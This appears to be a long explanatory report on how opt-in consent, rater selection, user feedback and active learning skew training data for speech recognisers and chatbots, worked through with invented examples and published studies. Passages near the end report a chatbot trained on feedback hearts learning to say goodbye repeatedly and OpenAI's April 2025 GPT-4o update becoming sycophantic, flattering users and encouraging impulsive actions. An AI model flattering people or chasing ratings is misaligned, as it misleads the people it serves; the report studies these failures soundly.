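When asked whether they would provide voice samples to improve recognition of diverse dialects, 75.5% of the survey's respondents said yes, 17.9% said maybe and 6.6% said no. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether badly served users withhold their data, and it suggests that many would share it. Willingness was lowest in Atlanta (62%), where the fewest people reported feeling excluded by the technology. It was 76% in Tucson, where the most people reported feeling excluded.

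This evidence is limited because the participants had volunteered for a study of speech technology, and there was no comparison group of mainstream speakers. Participants were also answering a hypothetical question about helping people who speak their dialect, which is rather different from letting a company keep recordings from their home. One participant who was willing to help also wanted to be paid. Still, the answers make it unsafe to assume that frustration always reduces people's willingness to consent.

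### Common Voice and the accents of volunteers

Volunteers for Common Voice, a project run by the non-profit Mozilla, read sentences aloud on its website and donate the recordings. Its 2021 English release contained 2,015 hours of validated speech from more than 75,000 people. Metzger and colleagues, citing audits of that release and a later one, report that mainstream US English is by far the most common accent.

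An open invitation can therefore attract a very large number of people and still produce data dominated by one accent. But we can't tell from Common Voice how much of this is consent bias. Mozilla didn't ask a fixed set of users for permission, so there is no consent rate. People may be missing because they refused, had never heard of the project, or had no time to read sentences to a website. Donating speech this way also takes far more effort than accepting a setting on a phone.

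Volunteers can also choose whether to state their accent, age and gender. Kolluri and colleagues point out that any comparison of groups in Common Voice covers only recordings with these labels. The version that Ginjala and colleagues used had about 16,400 English test recordings, of which 511 were labelled as Indian-accented. These numbers don't show how many Indian speakers contributed without stating their accent, so optional labelling can hide who is missing from the data.

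### What the gaps say about consent

These studies show that performance gaps exist and have lasted for years, but they do not isolate the effect of opt-in data collection. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio collected from the internet, without asking the speakers for permission. Other systems in these comparisons were trained on audiobooks or on speech that developers bought. The gaps in these systems can't result from users declining to share recordings.

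The timing also makes opt-in an unlikely explanation for the 2020 results. Koenecke and colleagues published them less than seven months after Apple switched to opt-in, so Apple's recogniser was probably trained mostly on speech collected before the change.

The results from the Pacific Northwest are only weak evidence that opt-in storage widens the gaps between groups. Apple and Google had made the storage of assistant recordings opt-in, and both showed a gap of 10 points between Black and white speakers, while Amazon, which relied on opt-out, showed a gap of 2. But the researchers tested Amazon's transcription service for businesses rather than Alexa, and each group had only four speakers. IBM had the widest gap, 14 points between Chicano and white speakers, even though it had no comparable home assistant.

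Speech recognition research supports the first half of the argument, that a group's share of the training data affects how well a system understands that group. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to select recordings, then training an existing recogniser further on them. This cut the word error rate for African American English by 7.7% in relative terms, and the disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%. Losing a group's data through refusals could therefore plausibly widen such a disparity.

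How much the gap would widen depends partly on where the rest of the training speech comes from. In an earlier invented example, opt-in collection reduced group B's share of product recordings from 11.1% to 7.7%. If those recordings made up 5% of all training speech, and group B supplied 10% of the remainder, its overall share would fall only from 10.1% to 9.9%. The effect would be larger if the company used product recordings for a final round of training, because recordings used in that round can influence a model out of proportion to their number.

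Companies publish almost nothing that would allow outsiders to work this out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, found that the five companies in the 2020 study had disclosed the racial gap neither before nor after it became public. To show what opt-in does, a company would have to publish:

- consent rates for each group of users, along with the share of its training speech that comes from people who opted in;
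- WER for each group on recordings from a random sample of users, paid to take part as Lin suggests;
- the results of training the same recogniser twice, once on the recordings people agreed to share and once on an equally large set in which each group's share matches its share of the recordings users make.

The third item would measure the effect of unequal consent rates. It would miss differences between volunteers and refusers within a group, so the company would also need to train a version on recordings from the paid users.

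Apple and Google switched to opt-in in 2019. If they still have their recognisers from before and after the switch, they could also test them all on one fixed set of recordings and publish the WER for each group. A wider gap between groups after the switch would not be enough to blame opt-in, because many other things changed in those years. The evidence would be stronger if Alexa, which stayed with opt-out, showed no similar change over the same period.

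## Whose preferences train chatbots?

Many chatbot requests have no single correct answer, unlike speech recognition, where the correct output is what the person actually said. Two people might ask the same question about a quarrel with a parent, one wanting sympathy and the other a plan. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of several answers is better (preference data), so the resulting chatbot depends on who does the judging.

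### How comparisons become a chatbot

OpenAI described the process in detail when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain, it had three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
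2. For about 33,000 prompts, a person ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

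P(a person prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. For each comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's actual choice. OpenAI minimised the mean of this loss, so this is also average-loss training. If a fraction *p* of comparisons favour X over Y, the mean loss is lowest when the formula gives X a probability of *p*. The reward margin, X's score minus Y's, is then ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

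In the third step, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the chatbot's answers drifted from those of the model it started with. If β is the strength of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of answering X rather than Y by e^(margin/β). A larger margin or a weaker penalty raises the odds of the winning answer more.

Preference judgements can come from hired annotators, volunteers in research projects, or users who press feedback buttons. A company chooses its annotators, so a skew among them is selection bias from hiring. Volunteers and users decide whether to contribute, so their judgements can also have consent bias.

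Users can influence training through the prompts they write, even when annotators do all the judging. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, after OpenAI notified them that it could train on their data. Most of these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Using only prompts from users who opt in would also affect which questions annotators see.

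### Two groups that want different answers

In the invented company, 80% of users are in group A and 20% are in group B, and 30% of A and 10% of B consent. Suppose that for some common prompt, people in A prefer answer X 80% of the time and people in B prefer answer Y 80% of the time. Each person who consents contributes one comparison.

| | A's share of comparisons | X wins | Reward margin for X |
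|---|---|---|---|
| A is 80% of users, everyone contributes | 80% | 68% | 0.75 |
| A is 80% of users, opt-in | 92.3% | 75% | 1.12 |
| A is 45% of users, everyone contributes | 45% | 47% | −0.12 |
| A is 45% of users, opt-in | 71.1% | 63% | 0.52 |

In the first two rows, B is poorly served whichever data is used. If the chatbot originally gave X and Y equally often and β is 0.5, it would answer X 82% of the time after training on everyone's preferences and 90% after training on the opt-in data. With β at 0.25, the figures are 95% and 99%. A representative sample therefore helps B a little when the drift penalty is strong and hardly at all when it is weak.

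Opt-in does more damage when the groups are closer in size. In the last two rows, Y would win if all users' comparisons were counted, but X wins among those the company receives. At these consent rates, X wins whenever A makes up more than a quarter of users.

The conflict would disappear if the two groups asked different questions, because the reward model scores each answer together with its prompt and could learn to favour Y for prompts that only people in B write. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that prompts usually separate people this neatly. It collects conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, and clusters opening prompts that are close in meaning. In 84% of these clusters, the mix of people was at least as varied as random sampling would produce. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came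 from seven religious and seven irreligious people. People who asked the same thing still rated answers differently.

### Who has done the judging

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen answered an anonymous demographic survey. Three-quarters of them were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each (about four people each), followed by American at 17%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the labellers for that earlier OpenAI project were more likely to be White and American.

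OpenAI also selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. It gave candidates a screening test and aimed for about 75% agreement with the researchers on ranking responses and identifying sensitive text. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who want something different from a chatbot. Even after screening, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

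Ouyang and colleagues checked how much the results depended on particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices they were trained on. Leaving out one group therefore made little difference, but the people left out had passed the same screening test as everyone else. A separate set of unscreened contractors also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, though they came from the same two companies as the screened contractors.

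Kirk and colleagues wanted a much broader group. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and set regional quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Participants were born in 75 countries. They wrote their own prompts, often about their values or controversial topics, and rated answers from up to four models. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

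Model rankings varied with where participants were from. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than it did overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among people in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then drew small samples of American or British participants, let each sample choose its favourite model, and measured how everyone else had rated that model. In the American data, all-male samples tended to choose models that served the whole population less well than those chosen by representative samples. All-White samples did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could therefore prefer an all-White sample to a representative one.

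This experiment comes closer than most to measuring how a skewed set of raters affects the people left out. But the sampled raters chose among finished models, so the result might differ for a model trained on their ratings. Training could also produce an answer that none of the 21 models gave.

Meta built a larger dataset, Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and with HH, an earlier dataset from Anthropic.

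| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People judging | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

Meta hired the annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. For each country, the dataset includes a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. In most earlier datasets, including InstructGPT's, a single person usually judged each comparison, so a disagreement between groups could look like random noise.

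### Raters can only choose from what they see

Recruiting raters better doesn't help if the answers they choose between are all much the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose the best of those, and the reward model gets no data on the religious reply they would have preferred.

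To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each everyday prompt, participants chose between answers that the researchers had written to express different values. The answers varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including commercial ones.

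People varied widely within every country, but in English all the models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The true match may be higher, because the main analysis left out cases in which people chose an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model over the specially written ones. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

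When a model gave four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking it for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

The variety of the answers had a large effect on training. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, had an AI judge choose the answer that better fitted one value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. Models trained on choices between the original answers expressed the value hardly any better than before, while those trained on choices between deliberately varied answers beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons. The judge made some mistakes, but it applied the same value throughout, so disagreement among raters can't explain why training on the original answers failed.

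In the two-group example, the company could persuade everyone in B to share their ratings and still learn nothing about Y if the chatbot never offers it.

### What training did to different groups

Older studies compared language models before and after this kind of training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) measured how closely models' answers to survey questions matched those of different groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

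| | Less than high school | Postgraduate |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (before) | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| text-davinci-003 (after) | 0.664 | 0.703 |

OpenAI's original model matched the least educated people best, and the later one matched postgraduates best. The later model matched both groups less well than the original did, so postgraduates gained only relative to the least educated. The two models differ in more than their raters, so the comparison can't show whose judgements caused the change.

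Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined the training stages separately in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They gave models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it, and asked the models to supply the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before any chatbot training, the models did about equally badly on all three, getting 5–8% right.

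Supervised fine-tuning helped every group, but Americans gained most. For one version of the French model Mistral, accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Across the models, a gap of about one point before training grew to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training made much less difference than supervised fine-tuning.

The models also moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. But OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than people, made the judgements used to train three of the four finished chatbots, so consent bias among raters can't directly explain the changes in those three.

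Ryan and colleagues also found that a skewed reward model doesn't always produce a skewed chatbot. One reward model, Starling, rated statements about almost every other country more negatively than statements about the United States. The chatbot trained with it didn't seem to pick up this bias.

Results for other languages give clearer evidence that missing data matters. The developers of the Tülu model meant to use English examples for supervised fine-tuning, but about 13% were in other languages, and the model improved at answering questions in most of the languages tested. It got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples. Another model, Zephyr, whose training examples were 99.9% English, got worse in six of nine languages.

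These were small models by current standards. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in values in much newer models, but they tested only finished models, so their survey can't show which stage of training was responsible.

### Who presses the buttons?

Users rate very few chatbot answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 answers, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the users never rated anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people give a heart to about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot.

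Much less is known about who gives feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. Among the 78 who had used none of the feedback features, the most common explanation was that they hadn't known about them.

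The survey isn't a reliable guide to ChatGPT's users in general. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and looked for people who had given feedback. They note that there is no public data on who uses ChatGPT or who rates its answers.

Unequal rating rates would add to the skew from unequal consent. If A's consenting users were twice as likely as B's to rate an answer, B's share of the comparisons in the first example would fall from 7.7% to 4%, and the reward margin for X would rise from 1.12 to 1.24. The margin could not exceed 1.39, the value from A's ratings alone.

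Developers can get feedback from more people by reading what they type. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange in each of two public collections of chatbot conversations, and found written feedback in 454 and 485 of them. The Cider Chat researchers could evaluate 67% of conversations by judging users' mood from their messages, compared with the 2% that had ratings.

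Training on the feedback in users' messages creates a different skew. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, because people often leave once they have what they want. Complaints are also hard to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback a noisy training signal and investigates whether some complaints result from unclear prompts or the chatbot's refusals. Consent still limits whose conversations developers can train on, whereas pressing a feedback button can override an opt-out.

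### When button presses train the model

Han and colleagues at Meta argue for training on user feedback because hired annotators may have different priorities from ordinary users. They trained a reward model to predict which answers users would give a heart, and combined it with two others that scored helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned people to chatbots trained with no weight, a small weight, or a larger weight on the heart score.

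| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Small | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. People had often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

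The original hearts came disproportionately from emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet also got the more cheerful chatbot, even if they had never sent a heart. The skew is between kinds of use rather than demographic groups, but it shows how feedback from a small fraction of interactions can change a product for everybody. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from a model trained on expert annotations, and the researchers question the experts' authority on what users want.

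In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

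Before the release, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the model's results on standard tests were generally good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the rollout started. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI thought the thumbs data was one of several changes that might have contributed, but it didn't publish a test that isolated the data's effect or compare people who rate answers with people who don't. Agreeable answers may appeal to most people in the moment, so ratings from every user might have caused the same problem. The trial also relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which made it a poor check on a model trained to get thumbs-ups.

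### How much do user ratings still matter?

User ratings are only one influence on a modern chatbot. By 2025, OpenAI was also rewarding answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A developer can check whether a sum is correct without relying on users who volunteer ratings.

AI feedback can replace many human judgements, as it did for the chatbots that learned from GPT-4. Developers can also change behaviour through prompts, without collecting new ratings. In the two-group example, they could write a principle that the chatbot should ask which kind of answer a person wants, even if most raters prefer X straight away.

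For these reasons, a fall in B's share of the ratings probably affects a chatbot less than the example suggests. But these methods can introduce their own skews. A written principle reflects the views of the people who write it, and an AI judge has preferences from its own training. The chatbots trained on GPT-4's judgements still moved towards American opinion. Developers also need realistic prompts, and if these come from consenting users, B's questions will be scarce whoever judges the answers.

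None of this settles real disagreements about which answer is best. In the American part of PRISM, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared up to four models. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that no single system can match everyone's preferences. They suggest giving more weight to a group's judgements of texts that particularly affect it, or building models that can adapt to different groups.

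Adapting answers to each group would work well in the two-group example. A chatbot that always answered X would give people the answer they prefer 68% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time in B. Answering X for A and Y for B would raise this to 80% in both groups. Even under opt-in, B supplies 20,000 comparisons, easily enough to detect such a clear preference, provided that B's volunteers want the same answers as the rest of B.

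Researchers still have little data for developing chatbots trained to suit individual users. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies such chatbots, relies on the conversations Kirk and colleagues collected in 2023 because few datasets link people's ratings to detailed information about them. A personalised chatbot also needs information about the person using it. Someone in B who shares nothing would probably get the default answer, which under opt-in is based mostly on data from A.

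## What happens when the system chooses which consented data to use?

A company that can afford to transcribe only some of the recordings users agree to share can use its current model to find the ones that would improve the next model most, a method called *active learning*. This can give an under-served group a far larger share of the transcripts than it has of the recordings. Companies can also do the opposite and keep only the recordings their model is already sure of, which tends to exclude the under-served group.

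### Labelling what the model finds hardest

Active learning usually works as a loop:

1. Train the model on the recordings that already have human transcripts.
2. Run it on the untranscribed recordings and score how uncertain it is about each one.
3. Pay people to transcribe the most uncertain recordings, and add them to the training data.
4. Repeat until the transcription budget runs out.

In *Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition*, Dossou (2023) ran the recogniser on each clip ten times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. The more the ten transcripts differed, the higher the clip's uncertainty score. The recogniser started with about 6,500 transcribed clips of general speech, and Dossou added 2,000 more in each of three rounds. Adding the most uncertain clips gave a word error rate of 10.1%, compared with 11.1% for clips chosen at random.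 On clinical speech, the rates were 24.6% and 35.7%. These comparisons cover only one of the four recognisers in the study.

In the first invented example, a random draw of 300 recordings from the opt-in pool would include about 23 from group B. Suppose the system instead selects the 300 most uncertain recordings, and these are 192 of group A's 4,800 (4%) and 108 of group B's 400 (27%). Group B then accounts for 36% of the new transcripts, though it supplies 7.7% of the pool and makes up 20% of users.

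All 108 recordings still come from people who agreed to share them. If everyone with a particular accent refused, none of the recordings would have that accent, and the scores would not show that it was missing.

### Does this narrow the gap?

In *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (2021), Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues trained a network to tell the letter "a" from "d" in artificial images, with red and blue letters standing in for two groups of people. In one dataset, one colour was rare. In the other, most examples of each letter had the same colour, so the network could use colour as a misleading shortcut. They labelled 10% of the images and measured the difference in accuracy between red and blue letters.

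| | Random choice | Equal numbers of each colour | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour rare | 4.7 points | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Colour linked to letter | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 3.6 points |

Active learning did this without any information about colour, and overall accuracy rose too. It probably did so well on the second dataset because the network found letters in the "wrong" colour hardest. The images were unusually clean, though, with no labelling errors, and the researchers repeated the experiment only three times.

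Selecting data by the model's uncertainty can also favour the group the model already handles better. In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the left caudate, a small brain structure, in synthetic scans. Half the scans had an unusually shaped caudate and were harder to outline. Choosing scans by the network's uncertainty across the whole image still added more of the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that this uncertainty mostly reflected other parts of the image. When they measured uncertainty only around the caudate, the method favoured the harder group.

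### When difficulty is a poor guide

A television in the background can make a recording as hard to transcribe as an unfamiliar accent can, but labelling the noisy recording teaches the model much less. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) found a similar problem with active learning, in which the system chooses the examples to be labelled, when it was used to train models that answer questions about pictures. Examples that the models struggled to learn made up 25–30% of the pool, and active learning kept choosing them. Active learning needed fewer labels than random choice only after the researchers removed these examples. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) also reports poor results for active learning, including on pools that combined several sources, as a pool of recordings from many homes and devices would.

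Branchaud-Charron and colleagues used a scoring rule meant to avoid noise. It gives higher scores to examples for which different versions of the network make different predictions, because more labels can resolve those differences. If every version's prediction is equally uncertain, the example itself may be ambiguous.

Difficult speech can also get unreliable labels. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared Amazon voice assistant recordings from 431 American ZIP codes where one demographic group made up at least 75% of residents and the recogniser did badly with recordings from all other ZIP codes. Three people transcribed each recording independently. All three disagreed on 26.2% of recordings from the badly served areas and 16.9% of those from elsewhere. The researchers suggest that transcribers may not know this kind of speech well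 enough. If so, active learning would send them more of the recordings they are most likely to get wrong.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) warns that excessive filtering of recordings can erase dialects and speech that switches between languages. It recommends keeping recordings that are difficult but valid, and proposes that native speakers help identify them.

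The model can also be wrong without being uncertain. In an earlier example, the recogniser always wrote "pen" when people in B said "pin". If it does so with high confidence, these recordings get low scores, so nobody transcribes them and the mistake remains after every round. *On Unsupervised Uncertainty-Driven Speech Pseudo-Label Filtering and Model Calibration* (2022) found that a filter based on uncertainty failed when speech differed too much from the training data. How well the filter worked depended on the model's calibration, meaning whether transcripts it rates as 90% likely to be right are right 90% of the time. A simple safeguard is to spend part of the budget on recordings chosen at random, which would eventually expose the "pin" problem if anyone in B had shared such a recording.

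### Keeping only what the system is sure of

Companies also train on machine transcripts, which are much cheaper than human ones. A recogniser, often a larger "teacher" model, transcribes the pool, and the next model learns from the results. To stop the teacher's mistakes from spreading, developers may discard transcripts with low confidence scores.

In Dheram and colleagues' data, the recogniser's average confidence was 11.7% lower in the badly served ZIP codes than overall. They did not test what a confidence filter would do to the training data, but the invented example can illustrate the possible effect. Suppose confidence scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0.80 in group A and 0.71 (about 11.7% lower) in group B, and a standard deviation of 0.10 in each.

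| Transcripts kept | From A | From B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,800 | 400 | 7.7% |
| Confidence above 0.7 | 4,038 | 210 | 4.9% |
| Confidence above 0.8 | 2,400 | 70 | 2.8% |

The stricter filter removes half of A's recordings and more than four-fifths of B's. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) found a similar pattern in tabular and face data, where stricter limits on uncertainty could widen the gap in representation between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that keeping only confident predictions usually improves average accuracy, so a company that doesn't check each group may think the filter is working well.

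Filters can distort tests too. Dheram and colleagues removed the 3.9% of recordings with the lowest confidence before measuring errors, because these are typically noise. Some may have come from people whose speech the recogniser transcribed very badly, which would make the measured gap too small. Software that rejects recordings without speech can cause a similar problem. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) found that such software was less reliable for people with certain speech disorders.

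Confidence filtering seems to matter less as teachers improve. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019), discarding 60% of machine transcripts worked best for noisy speech and cut the word error rate (WER) by a relative 22.7%. *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022) reports that filtering had helped with a small teacher but not with a large one. In *StreamHear* (2026), training on all the machine transcripts gave a WER of 6.6% on one test, compared with 6.9% for the most confident quarter. For noisy recordings, *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026) found that filtering was still difficult, although a perfect filter would have improved results further. These experiments report averages across speakers, so they can't show who gains or loses from filtering.

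Keeping every machine transcript is also risky, because the worst-served speakers get the worst transcripts. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) measures how much machine labels help each group with a *benefit ratio*, the gain from adding machine labels divided by the gain from adding correct ones. A negative ratio means the machine labels made the model worse for that group. In a test on detecting toxic comments with 400 human labels, the ratio was 29% for harmless comments that mentioned white people but −14% for harmless comments that mentioned Latino people. With 800 human labels and balanced data, every group benefited.

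Machine transcripts can still help an under-served group if the teacher model is good enough. Dheram and colleagues used a teacher that was more accurate than their existing model and had a smaller accuracy gap between areas. They used machine transcripts to raise the badly served ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%. The word error rate (WER) in these areas went from 56.3% higher than elsewhere to 46.2% higher. In relative terms, WER fell by 5% in the badly served areas and rose by 1.6% elsewhere.

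### Correcting for the choice

Active learning deliberately selects hard recordings for transcription, so the transcribed recordings don't represent the pool. A company that used them to estimate the model's average error on the pool would usually get a figure that is too high. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that remove this bias.

Take a pool of ten recordings. Eight have an error of 0.1 and two have an error of 0.6, so the average is 0.2. The company will transcribe one, and chooses each easy recording with probability 0.05 and each hard one with probability 0.3. The expected error of its choice is

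8 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.4

which is twice the true average. The correction multiplies the error by 1/(*Nq*), where *N* is the size of the pool and *q* is the chosen recording's probability of selection. An easy recording gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.05) = 2, and a hard one gets 1/(10 × 0.3) = 1/3. Both then give the right answer, since 2 × 0.1 and 1/3 × 0.6 both equal 0.2.

The result is exact because the probability of choosing each recording is proportional to its error, which Farquhar and colleagues prove is ideal. A real company doesn't know the errors in advance, so its estimates would vary, but they would still average 0.2.

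If the company transcribes *M* recordings without repeats, the weight for the *m*th one is

v = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

where *q* is now the probability of choosing it from those that remain. When *M* is 1, this reduces to 1/(*Nq*). When the company transcribes the whole pool, every weight is 1.

The method works only if every recording has some chance of selection. Recordings from people who refused have none, so the weights can recover the average for the consented pool but not for all users. Weighting for consent is a separate problem.

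Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction for testing, where it has little downside. In training, it improved a simple linear model but made neural networks slightly worse in most of their experiments. A network tends to fit its training data too closely, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. Selecting hard examples makes them look larger, so the two biases partly cancel out.

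The correction restores the pool's original proportions, so it could also undo the benefit of active learning for group B. In the earlier example of a model with one adjustable setting, B's error was 0.85 when it supplied 7.7% of the data. If B's share rose to 36%, its error would fall to 0.41, while A's would rise from 0.006 to 0.13. Correcting the weights would reverse both changes.

### Sending the next label to the worst-served group

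A company that knows which group each recording comes from can use the groups' error rates directly to choose training data. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) proposes taking each new training example from the group the current model serves worst.

The rule has these effects when applied to transcription in the larger invented example, where 240,000 people in A and 20,000 in B each share one recording. As before, a group with *n* transcripts has a WER of 5 + 1000/√*n*.

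| Transcripts the company can afford | Random choice: A's WER, B's WER | Worst group first: A's WER, B's WER |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 11.0, 25.8 | 13.2, 13.2 |
| 60,000 | 9.2, 19.7 | 10.0, 12.1 |
| 260,000 (the whole pool) | 7.0, 12.1 | 7.0, 12.1 |

With a small budget, the rule halves B's WER and closes the gap. With a budget of 60,000 transcripts, it runs out of B's recordings and takes every further transcript from A, and the gap widens again to 5 points. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) assumes a source that can supply an example from any group on request, which a pool of volunteers can't guarantee.

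Danaee and colleagues combined the two approaches by multiplying each scan's uncertainty by a weight that is larger for the group with worse results. If one group scores half a standard deviation below average and the other half a standard deviation above, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A scan from the worse-served group then gets the same priority with about 37% as much uncertainty. The method also measured uncertainty only around the caudate. Compared with choosing scans by uncertainty across the whole image, it reduced the disparity between groups by 75% when the deformation was strong and 86% when it was weak.

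A smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean the under-served group is much better off. In a separate test, Danaee and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of ordinary and unusual scans. It scored 0.93 on the ordinary scans and 0.88 on the unusual ones, where 1 is a perfect outline. A model trained only on unusual scans scored 0.88 on the ordinary scans and 0.89 on the unusual ones. The gap almost vanished, mainly because scores on ordinary scans fell.

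Choosing data by group also requires information that privacy protections may remove. Danaee and colleagues describe a 2024 method that needs group labels only for a validation set, the data used to check the model during development. A company could get these labels from a small panel of people who agree to state their accent or age, without asking every user.

With chatbots, the system can choose which answers to ask people to compare. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measured how far a system fell short of what the worst-served group wanted, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Choosing comparisons actively improved the score from 1.091 to 1.080 in a study of coffee ratings and from 1.099 to 1.070 in one of text completions. These gains are small, and some of the improvement may have come from elsewhere, because the active method also scaled its scores differently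 from the method it was compared with.

### When phones do the training

In federated learning, recordings stay on users' phones, which send only model updates to a server. This might bring in people who refuse to let a company store their voice, but the state of their phones then affects who contributes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) described systems in which a phone trained only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Such rules favour people with home Wi-Fi who charge their phones overnight. Someone who relies on mobile data may agree to take part and never contribute. Servers may also stop waiting for slow phones, which are often cheaper or older.

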